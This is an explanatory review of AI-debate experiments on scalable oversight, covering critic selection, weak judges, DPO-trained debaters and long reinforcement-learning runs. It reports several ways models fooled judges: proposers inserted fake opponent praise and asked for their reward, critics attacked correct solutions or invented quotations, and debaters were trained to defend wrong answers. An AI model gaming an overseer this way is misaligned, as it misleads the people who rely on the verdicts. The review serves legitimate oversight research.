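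Results also differed between problems, despite the overall null result. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, stronger critics helped because they more often produced a numerical counterexample. One of these problems asks for the expected number of steps until a random walk on a tree with *N* arms of length *M* has visited every point. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from a single sample, which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. In a weak critique, the critic worked out this case and also got 6, leaving the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In a strong critique, the critic got 4 and declared the formula wrong, which cut that chance to zero.

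The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. Both critiques got the sum wrong, and the strong one won because its wrong answer happened to disagree with the formula. The verdict was right, but the judge evidently didn't check the calculation, and a critic could use an equally wrong calculation to get a correct solution rejected. Selecting for a low score doesn't distinguish between wrong calculations that sink a flawed solution and those that sink a correct one.

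On another problem, even the strongest critics found no working counterexample, and selecting them lowered accuracy. One of them listed three supposed flaws in a faulty program and tried specific inputs, but the program handled those inputs correctly.

Rebuttals raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it on Lean. The proposer's win rate on Lean rose sharply, so rebuttals there mainly helped the proposer win with wrong proofs. Letting the proposer think longer, using as many tokens as a full debate, helped more than debate did on Lean but less on LiveCodeBench and ARC.

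The main pattern held with other debaters and judges, with 30 randomly chosen questions, and, on LiveCodeBench, with a judge that could reason before answering. It is much less certain that stronger critics don't help, because the margins of error grow with *m* and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Later training runs have also produced conflicting results on whether a fixed critic is enough.

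### How able the judge and critic must be

If an ordinary critic is often enough, it matters how good it has to be. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models without selection or training. In each pair, the stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged. The critic could agree with the proposer, so it worked more like a second examiner than a committed opponent.

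The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The table shows the change in this score from consultancy to debate. The code problems are from programming contests, and the puzzles are from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the set that Arcadia Alignment used.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
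|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. On code, the pair with the widest gap in problem-solving ability gained nothing, so a large gap is not enough. According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions separate the pairs that benefited from the rest. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's statements.

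In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. Macro-F1 can rise just because a judge that accepts almost every solution starts rejecting more of them, but that would have led it to reject more correct solutions too.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

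The two conditions are still a hypothesis because they rest on only five pairs. Both were unmet in the same two pairs, so their separate effects are unknown, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. In addition, the critics were not trying to deceive anyone. A judge that relies on a better-informed critic will do well while the critic is honest, but will be easy to mislead if the critic learns to benefit from false objections.

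### What selection can't reveal

Arcadia Alignment regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Selection and training differ most on behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. If one solution in a thousand contains a trick that always fools the judge, a pool of 50 solutions has only about a 5% chance of including it. Selection samples from the same starting model every time, so the trick stays rare, whereas training can make it slightly more common each time it appears, until it dominates.

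Selection also works on each problem separately, whereas in training a habit that helps a little on every problem can spread. Khan and colleagues' model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers limited the length. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques until they won almost every debate. Best-of-*n* would pick the longest critiques in a pool, but it couldn't produce ones longer than the model already writes.

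When the pool of solutions is fixed, a larger *n* makes the estimate noisier. At *n* = 20, the selected solution has an 88% chance of being among the top five of 50, so the result for each problem depends largely on those five. With ten problems in a domain, a single unusual solution can affect the domain's result.

Selection can underrate honest players for the same reason. On the problem where no critic found a counterexample, a trained critic might have learned how to look for one. Arcadia Alignment's debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Training could correct that habit or teach critics to make false objections more convincing. When Arnesen and colleagues updated their debaters' weights through preference learning, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

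## Debaters trained by imitation and self-play preference learning

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate reading questions from the same collection that Arnesen and colleagues later used. Here too, the judge could not see the passage. Two copies of the debater each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models at the company had failed to engage with their opponents. A program marked which quotations came from the passage, and the judge picked an answer.

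The debater learned by PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirchner and colleagues later used for their provers. The winning argument received a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument received an equal penalty, whichever answer was right. Meanwhile, the judge trained on the true answers to 1,586 questions. The table shows its accuracy on 500 other questions and that of a "blind" judge that trained on the same questions but saw no arguments.

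| Training step | Judge | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the judge is an average over the same set of weaker and stronger debaters, so the rise of 4.6 points comes from training the judge. Measuring the effect of training the debaters requires holding the judge fixed and comparing debaters. The debaters became more persuasive with training, but Radhakrishnan found no strong effect on the judge's accuracy and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough. Arnesen and colleagues therefore say the project failed to show that training debaters makes judgements significantly more accurate.

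The project also produced an early case of judge hacking. In initial runs, when the judge was not being trained alongside the debater, the debater learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the right answer looked correct at first glance, then asserting that a closer look favoured the other one. The judge rated these arguments highly. Training the judge in parallel solved the problem, much as retraining the verifier does in prover–verifier games.

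### Imitation first, then self-play

Arnesen and colleagues kept the hidden story and the assigned sides in their 2024 experiment, but froze the judge while the debaters learned. They also gave each debater two turns. Both debaters wrote an opening speech at the same time, then a second speech after reading the opponent's first.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, tuned on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies that included human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. The untuned model was overconfident, which makes a poor reward. It also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time before the consultant was trained. Roughly one in ten of the human verdicts may have been wrong, so the tuned judge may have learned some human mistakes.

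The debaters started from a version of the small open model Llama-3-8B that can read a whole story. They first learned by imitating 2,574 speeches, some from human debaters and the rest from the GPT-4-Turbo debaters that Khan and colleagues had strengthened with best-of-32 selection.

Self-play then supplied pairs of speeches to compare. For each debate, the program designated one side as the target, which wrote two versions of its opening while the opponent wrote one. After each opening, the target wrote two versions of its second speech, producing four complete debates and three pairs of competing speeches. A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in the target's answer, averaged over the debates that contained the speech. For example, if the debates following one opening ended with confidences of 70% and 50%, and those following the other ended with 45% and 35%, the openings'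 rewards would be 0.6 and 0.4.

Each question goes through this twice, once with each side as the target, so 1,252 questions yield 7,512 pairs. The process doesn't use the true answers. Half of the pairs consist of two speeches for the wrong answer, and the model learns from these to defend falsehoods more persuasively.

### The loss, term by term

Standard direct preference optimization (DPO) records only which speech in a pair is better, so a difference of two percentage points in the judge's confidence counts as much as one of twenty. Arnesen and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing label with a target probability. For speeches *y*₀ and *y*₁ with rewards *r*(*y*₀) and *r*(*y*₁), the target is

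$$P^*=\sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0)-r(y_1)]\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function and γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how much a given difference matters. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 give a target of 80%. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give 53%, so a near-tie hardly changes the model.

The model's own preference between the two speeches depends on how much training has shifted the probability of each. For a speech *y* in response to prompt *x*, the shift is

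$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model writes the speech, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for a reference model that stays fixed. The preference is then

$$P_\theta=\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_0)-s(y_1)]\big).$$

The constant β, here 0.5, determines how far the model must move from the reference to express a given preference. If the model has not moved, both shifts are zero and *P*<sub>θ</sub> is 50%.

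The loss combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}=H(P^*,P_\theta)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x).$$

*H* is the cross-entropy, −*P*\* log *P*<sub>θ</sub> − (1 − *P*\*) log(1 − *P*<sub>θ</sub>), which is smallest when *P*<sub>θ</sub> equals *P*\*. To reach the 80% target, the model has to make the ratio of the better speech's probability to the worse one's about 16 times what it was under the reference model, since e<sup>7 × 0.2 / 0.5</sup> ≈ 16. For the near-tie, the factor is 1.3. Standard DPO has a target of 100% in both cases, so it keeps increasing the ratio without limit.

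The last term is an ordinary imitation loss on the better speech, *y*<sub>w</sub>, with a small weight α of 0.005. *H* depends only on how the two speeches compare, so a model could reduce it by making both less likely, the worse one more so. The imitation term discourages that. (Arnesen and colleagues print it with a plus sign and no logarithm, but minimising that would make good speeches rarer, which is the opposite of what they intend.)

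After one iteration, debaters trained on a graded reward based on the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 67% of debates against debaters trained with standard DPO, and those trained on a reward based on the log-odds won 71%. Both narrowly lost to debaters whose reward used the confidence itself.

### What the training curve follows

Training had two iterations. The imitation-trained model generated the first 7,512 pairs, and the model trained on those generated another 7,512. Arnesen and colleagues then pooled all the pairs and trained on them, starting again from the imitation-trained model. Their results come from checkpoints saved during this last run.

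The curve from weak to strong debaters therefore tracks one model as it trains on a fixed dataset, not successive rounds of self-play. The training data are complete before the curve begins, so no debater adapts to an opponent between the first checkpoint and the last. Finding out whether a second iteration of self-play helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones would require comparing the final models of the two iterations.

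The checkpoints debated one another on 433 new questions, swapping sides so that neither benefited from the easier answer. Win rates implied by their Elo ratings rose from 31% for the imitation-trained model to 67% for the fully trained one. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its direct matches against the imitation-trained one. When each checkpoint debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model.

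The dishonest debater's win rate fell by the same 4 points. Accuracy averaged 77% over all checkpoints, so the win rate fell from about 25% to about 21%, a loss of about one in six of the debates that dishonest debaters used to win. Arnesen and colleagues report a *p*-value below one in a million. But 4 points is only about 17 of the 433 questions, and 17 changed verdicts can't produce a *p*-value that low even if they all favor the honest debater. The test must use several debates per question or several checkpoints, and those verdicts are not fully independent.

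### Dishonest consultants gained what dishonest debaters lost

Arnesen and colleagues also used the same method to train consultants, which argue without an opponent. The judge sided with the imitation-trained consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one 50% of the time (the paper also gives this second figure as 52%). Judge accuracy averaged 68% and showed no trend.

The flat accuracy hides a large change in deception. With *c* and *w* again for the shares of honest and dishonest consultants who convince the judge, accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2 and the overall win rate is (*c* + *w*)/2. Taking accuracy as 68% throughout, the two equations give these estimates:

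| Consultant | Honest, convinces the judge | Dishonest, convinces the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 54% | 18% |
| Fully trained | 68% | 32% |

Dishonest consultants thus became nearly twice as successful with training, while dishonest debaters became slightly less successful. The base model, the judge and the stories were the same in both cases. However, the consultants' low starting point may exaggerate their improvement. The judge was trained on transcripts of humans and GPT-4-Turbo, and Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the small model's early arguments often failed to persuade it because they were worse or only unfamiliar.

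### More quotation, little rebuttal

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitation-trained model's. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, although this change was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first. Formatting may explain part of the consultant's drop in quoting. In one published transcript, it still quotes the story but uses ordinary quotation marks instead of the tags that the checking program detects.

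Arnesen and colleagues then had an untuned GPT-4o judge the same models. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Apparently the debaters had learned to persuade more widely, while the consultants had learned tricks that suited one judge. The result is good evidence that the debaters weren't just exploiting one judge's quirks, but weaker evidence that they were honest. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same company and may share blind spots, and a trick that fooled both would also produce a high correlation.

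To see how much rebuttal mattered, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with single consultancy, double consultancy and an intermediate version called ensembled consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer. A question counts as easy if the imitation-trained debater chose the right side when allowed to choose, which it did for 66% of questions.

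| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounts for 4 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate, and reading the two cases side by side accounts for another 3. Rebuttal accounts for at most the remaining 2 points, nearly all of them on hard questions, where dishonest debaters still won about a third of the time.

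Even those 2 points may not come from rebuttal, because consultants and debaters also train differently. Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models with only one turn, so that neither speaker could respond to the other, and the judge was just as accurate as with two turns. With one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and at the start of training it was equally accurate on both. In the second half of training, it judged every debate checkpoint more accurately than every consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore seems to improve the speeches themselves, whether or not the debaters respond to each other.

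The rebuttals were also poor. In one transcript, a fully trained debater says that its opponent's quotation does not appear in the story, although the program has verified that it does. The debater then repeats the same quotation word for word, calling it the actual text.

Better debaters might write more useful rebuttals, but the judge would still have to use them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, with no hidden text. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single consultant didn't help them. Weaker models mostly had no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't separate the effect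 of rebuttal from the benefit of hearing both sides. It does suggest that the 2024 result, in which rebuttal made no difference to a model's judgments, may not apply to people. Even so, people sided with the dishonest debater 42% of the time.

### Whether quotation would hold back a better liar

Arnesen and colleagues see signs that further training would make judgements more accurate. Whether it would depends on why quotations help. They help partly because the right answer usually has better passages to support it, and partly because every verified quotation lets the judge read a little more of the hidden story, whichever side it comes from. If two debaters quoted the whole story between them, the judge would be accurate even if honesty gave neither debater an advantage.

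The earlier project at Anthropic fits this second explanation. Radhakrishnan would have penalised debaters if they had started quoting dramatically more, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training, and judge accuracy didn't clearly rise with the debaters' skill. In the 2024 project, the amount quoted nearly doubled and accuracy rose. The two projects differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter. Capping the number of quoted words and training again would test the explanation directly.

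If disclosure explains much of the gain, the gain is limited, because speeches have a maximum length and many of the published ones break off mid-sentence. The imitation-trained debater wasted much of this space by repeating the same sentence several times, so further training could replace filler with evidence. A stronger model would start with less filler to replace.

Genuine quotations can also support a lie. In one of Radhakrishnan's transcripts, the debaters argue about where a character called Dan takes another called Blote. The answer is a prison, but Dan has told Blote that it is a time machine factory. The dishonest debater quotes Blote admiring what he takes to be the assembly area, and the program verifies every word. The honest debater quotes the decisive passage, in which Dan thinks of the place as "where they do time", but the program marks it as unverified. The program's matching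 was strict enough to reject a quotation over a harmless slip. The debater was the strongest in the project, trained for 50 steps and used with best-of-16 selection.

An opponent might still discourage superficial tricks, since Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported assertion looks weaker next to a speech full of evidence. But Radhakrishnan's debaters learned their stock opening even though the judge read an opposing argument beside it. They used it particularly when defending wrong answers, so the honest side could not offset it by using the same opening.

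The 2024 experiment could hardly have revealed a dishonest debater more capable than its judge, because an 8-billion-parameter model argued before a tuned GPT-4-Turbo and its only advantage was having read the story. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might win with obfuscated arguments, and that access to a text may be a poor substitute for superior reasoning. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, one of the three authors, was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to lie and manipulate. He replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point this out, but that part of debate had made the least difference in the experiment.

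Michael also pointed out that a more accurate judge is only a step toward training a model that gives more accurate answers itself. Assigning sides can't do this directly, because the model gets the same reward for winning with a wrong answer as with a right one. In the reinforcement learning runs of Kenton and colleagues, the model defends its own solution, so a judge that rewards correct solutions also trains the model to find them.

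## Debaters trained by long reinforcement learning runs

In the 2026 training runs, a proposer tries to solve a problem and a critic, if there is one, comments on the solution. By default, neither is told to lie, but a model can still end up defending a wrong answer without being assigned one. Dishonesty therefore appears as convincing wrong solutions from the proposer or false objections from the critic.

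### Training with no opponent

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou studied a proposer without a critic, so only the proposer could deceive. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. In each of two iterations, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and trained with DPO to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. This is preference learning rather than a long reinforcement learning run, but it isolates the effect of training for a judge's approval. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study.

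On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. A simple identity limits how far the two can diverge. If a share *a* of the answers is correct, then

$$\text{pass rate}-a=(1-a)\times\text{false acceptance rate}-a\times\text{false rejection rate},$$

so the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. Here the ceiling was 79 percentage points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points. It had fewer wrong answers left to disguise, but the judge still accepted 54% of them after training, so a small gap doesn't mean that a judge is hard to fool.

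To test whether training had simply made the model a more lenient judge of its own answers, Zhou had the untrained model judge the trained model's answers to 128 of the test problems. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training. The false acceptance rate also rose when other developers' models were the judges, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B. The wrong answers accepted after training were neatly laid out and shorter than those accepted before, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou used the same method to reward correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap hardly changed.

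Training for approval doesn't always end this way. When Gemma-3-12B played both roles, the pass rate increasingly exceeded accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

Zhou also reduced false acceptances by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer also worked as a training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

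Having the judge commit to its own answer first only works if the judge can solve the problems. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of them as a judge, while the model it was judging, which had reasoning switched off, got only a fifth right. Scalable oversight has to deal with the reverse, where the judge is weaker than the model it judges. On programming problems, where the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first widened the gap between approval and correctness from 59 to 64 points. A judge like that needs more capable help, which the critic is supposed to provide in debate.

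### A critic that learns to condemn everything

In 2026, one team trained debaters on the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The proposer and the critic both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A second set of runs used the original Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge instead.

In the two-turn version, the critic comments on the proposed solution and the judge decides. In the four-turn version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic makes a final statement. At each training step the models held eight debates on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. The team compared debate with two alternatives, training the proposer on the judge's approval alone and training it on the correct answers. The published curves come from one random seed.

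The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate ended up between the two comparison runs, as the team had hoped. With the stronger judge, all the runs performed similarly. That judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

Meanwhile, in the four-turn run with the weak judge, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's agreement with the truth also fell, but more slowly and by less.

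Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotional language. For instance, it complained that a correct answer to a calculation was not a complete proof. In the four-turn version, it learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then call the solution incorrect in its last.

This reversal works because of the order of turns. The proposer's only reply comes after a critique that contains nothing to rebut, so the proposer can't answer the real attack that follows. The critic also has the last word in the two-turn version, where the proposer never gets to reply.

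The reward gives the critic no reason to avoid false objections. When the solution is correct, a critic that admits this will almost certainly lose. A critic that raises a false objection wins if the judge believes it, and gets no extra penalty if the judge doesn't. The team proposed two possible fixes: penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They were unsure whether such fixes would make the game robust or just lead to subtler tricks.

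It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge rejected so many of its correct solutions. The explanation probably lies in how the training computes rewards. It compares each solution with the average of the eight attempts at the same problem, so only differences between attempts matter. Take a problem where four of the eight attempts are correct, with made-up acceptance rates:

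| | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Average | Advantage of a correct attempt over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| After the critic has learned to attack everything | 30% | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones. The training signal is a third as strong, so learning should slow down, and it would stop if the judge came to reject correct and wrong solutions equally often. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that the critic is hacking the judge.

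### Debate against a frozen judge at Google DeepMind

The largest of these experiments, which Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, had a different result. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both debaters and can reason privately before it writes. The frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The debating model starts slightly below that rate and soon exceeds it.

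They compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. One rewards the proposer when the judge, who reads only the solution, accepts it. The other rewards the proposer for matching the reference answer, so its results show roughly what perfect judging could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's MCC over training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls steadily |
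| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Stays stable for much longer |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two comparison runs, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the later part of the curves more important. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, so the judge was accepting more solutions even though fewer were correct. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. On a task without reference answers, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak.

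Part of the difference may come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the comparison run's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Each step of a debate run therefore optimizes less against the judge than a step of the comparison run. Slower learning alone would probably have delayed both the peak and the decline, but accuracy in the debate runs reached its plateau about 40% of the way through and had not collapsed by the end. Training with the judge alone at the lower rate would show how much of the stability is due to the critic.

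### How the proposers cheated

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that praised its own solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped difficult steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's reasoning.

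In one problem from this run, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer reasons that any of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile, which makes 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. It then makes up a reply from an absent opponent, who confirms that he "can't find flaws", calls the answer an "easy win", and ends by repeating that it wants its reward.

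The judge accepted the answer after checking that the solution was consistent with its own assumption about letter 9, but did not check whether the assumption was true. Letter 9 may already be typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 1 places for letter 9 in the order, plus one case in which it is already typed. That gives *k* + 2 orders for each set of *k* letters, and 704 in total.

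Kenton and colleagues didn't see these tricks late in the debate runs, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. They can't fully explain why a critic prevents the tricks. A plausible reason is that fake praise from an opponent is less convincing when the real opponent speaks next.

Two other attempts to protect the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. A solution that looks easier to check is therefore not necessarily harder to fake.

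Tricks that fool the judge also seem to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the model rewarded for correct answers did noticeably better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. This gap was much smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. A skill such as counting arrangements helps with only some problems, while confident language may raise the judge's ratings on all of them.

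### What the critic learned

By default, the critic was instructed to be honest, confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that change the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

The mature critic mostly used two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often persuaded the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number could be complex, which won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

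Two published debates show the judge responding to a true objection and a false one. In the first, 65% of the way through training, the proposer must minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It uses the smallest value allowed by one necessary condition, without checking that any three numbers reach that value. The critic points out that none do. The judge works through the algebra, agrees and rejects the solution. In the second, 60% of the way through, the proposer correctly finds two values for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic accuses it of treating the case of a zero first term inconsistently. The judge checks that case, finds nothing wrong and accepts the solution.

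In both debates, the judge did the mathematics instead of choosing the more confident speaker. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when judges treated critiques as claims to check. This judge evidently did so, and the run lasted long enough for the critic to have learned to exploit a judge that didn't.

That result depends on limiting how much the critic can write. In a post summarising the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the critic's judge hacking made accuracy collapse in preliminary runs without a limit. They settled on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics in proportion to the excess. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless some rule restrains the players.

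A word limit is crude because it restricts good critiques as well as bad ones. Explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words, and the judge would miss an error that a short critique couldn't explain. The limit leaves the critic less room to overwhelm the judge, but it doesn't make the critic more truthful.

The critic could have been more truthful, since the model can learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In a separate experiment, the proposer stayed fixed and the critic trained on reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions well when its reward depended only on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy to learn from or may change its verdict too rarely. The runs without word limits suggest that overwhelming the judge was easier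 to learn than persuading it of the truth.

How much a lying critic matters depends on what the debate is for. Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first turn after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie, provided that the proposer ends up honest and correct. They admit that their critics, which used capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw, fell short of this ideal. A lying critic would be a bigger problem for someone who wanted to run whole debates after training to catch a misbehaving model, because each false objection that convinced the judge would be a false alarm.

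### Whether the players went in circles

A stable win rate doesn't show that learning has stopped. If the proposer wins 70% of debates both halfway through a run and at the end, both players may have stayed the same, or both may have improved by the same amount. They might also be cycling through the same strategies, as Irving and colleagues warned.

To tell these cases apart, Kenton and colleagues matched each player with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, saved 5% of the run apart. In the first 40% or so of training, later proposers did better than earlier ones against the same critic. In about the first 25%, later critics did better than earlier ones against the same proposer. After those points, neither improved consistently. In a cycle, each player would keep countering the other's latest strategy, and so would keep gaining on recent opponents. The researchers saw no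 clear sign of this.

The test is better evidence against fast cycles than against slow ones. A drift that takes half the run would produce only small differences between neighbouring checkpoints, and noise could hide them. Matching a late proposer with a critic from early in training would directly test whether the proposer had lost any defences. The win rates come from the judge's verdicts, so they show when the players stopped becoming more persuasive but not whether they had become honest.

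### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge could hardly solve a problem itself, so it had to rely more on what the players wrote.

The critic responded by bluffing, regularly inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold type and capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. Its MCC held up much less well than the ordinary judge's had in debate, but better than that of a weakened judge with no critic.

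Anyone can expose a made-up quotation by checking it against the solution in the transcript, but this judge had little opportunity to do so. Unlike the debates about hidden stories, the mathematics debates had no program to check quotations. Adding one would take little work and would remove one of the critic's common tricks, though it wouldn't stop the false claims about misreading.

With the weakened judge, adding a third turn in which the proposer answers the critique kept the MCC higher than in the two-turn debate, and accuracy came close to that of the two-turn debate with the ordinary judge. In one example, the critic tells the judge to look carefully at a derivative that has no error in it, without saying what is wrong. The proposer explains why the derivative is right, and the judge correctly accepts the solution.

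Given the chance to reply, the proposer learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in turn, so the debate became no more civil, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding a reply brought no further advantage, apparently because two turns already kept the judge accurate.

The weakened judge's MCC still declined in the three-turn debates. It started lower than the ordinary judge's MCC in two-turn debates but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. That would fit the invented acceptance rates above, since the proposer can still learn from a judge that makes many errors, as long as correct solutions keep doing better than wrong ones.

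### Models instructed to deceive

In another set of runs, the proposer was prompted to deceive by working out the right answer in private, planting one subtle error and presenting a wrong answer convincingly. These instructions resemble those for a sneaky prover, but the reward was different. Kirchner and colleagues penalised a sneaky prover for a persuasive correct solution, whereas this proposer earned its reward whenever the judge accepted the solution.

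At first the proposer clumsily followed the prompt. It gave answers that its working didn't support and sometimes revealed that it was following an instruction, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In one problem, it ruled out every case it considered but still answered 1,024, which the judge rejected. Later in training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, with or without a critic.

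A prompt to deceive can't be much of an obstacle if correct solutions win more often. The experiment is weak evidence about a model whose own goals favor deception, and Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test. But it does show that the sneaky prover's persistence depends on its reward, since the deception disappeared under the same prompt with a neutral reward.

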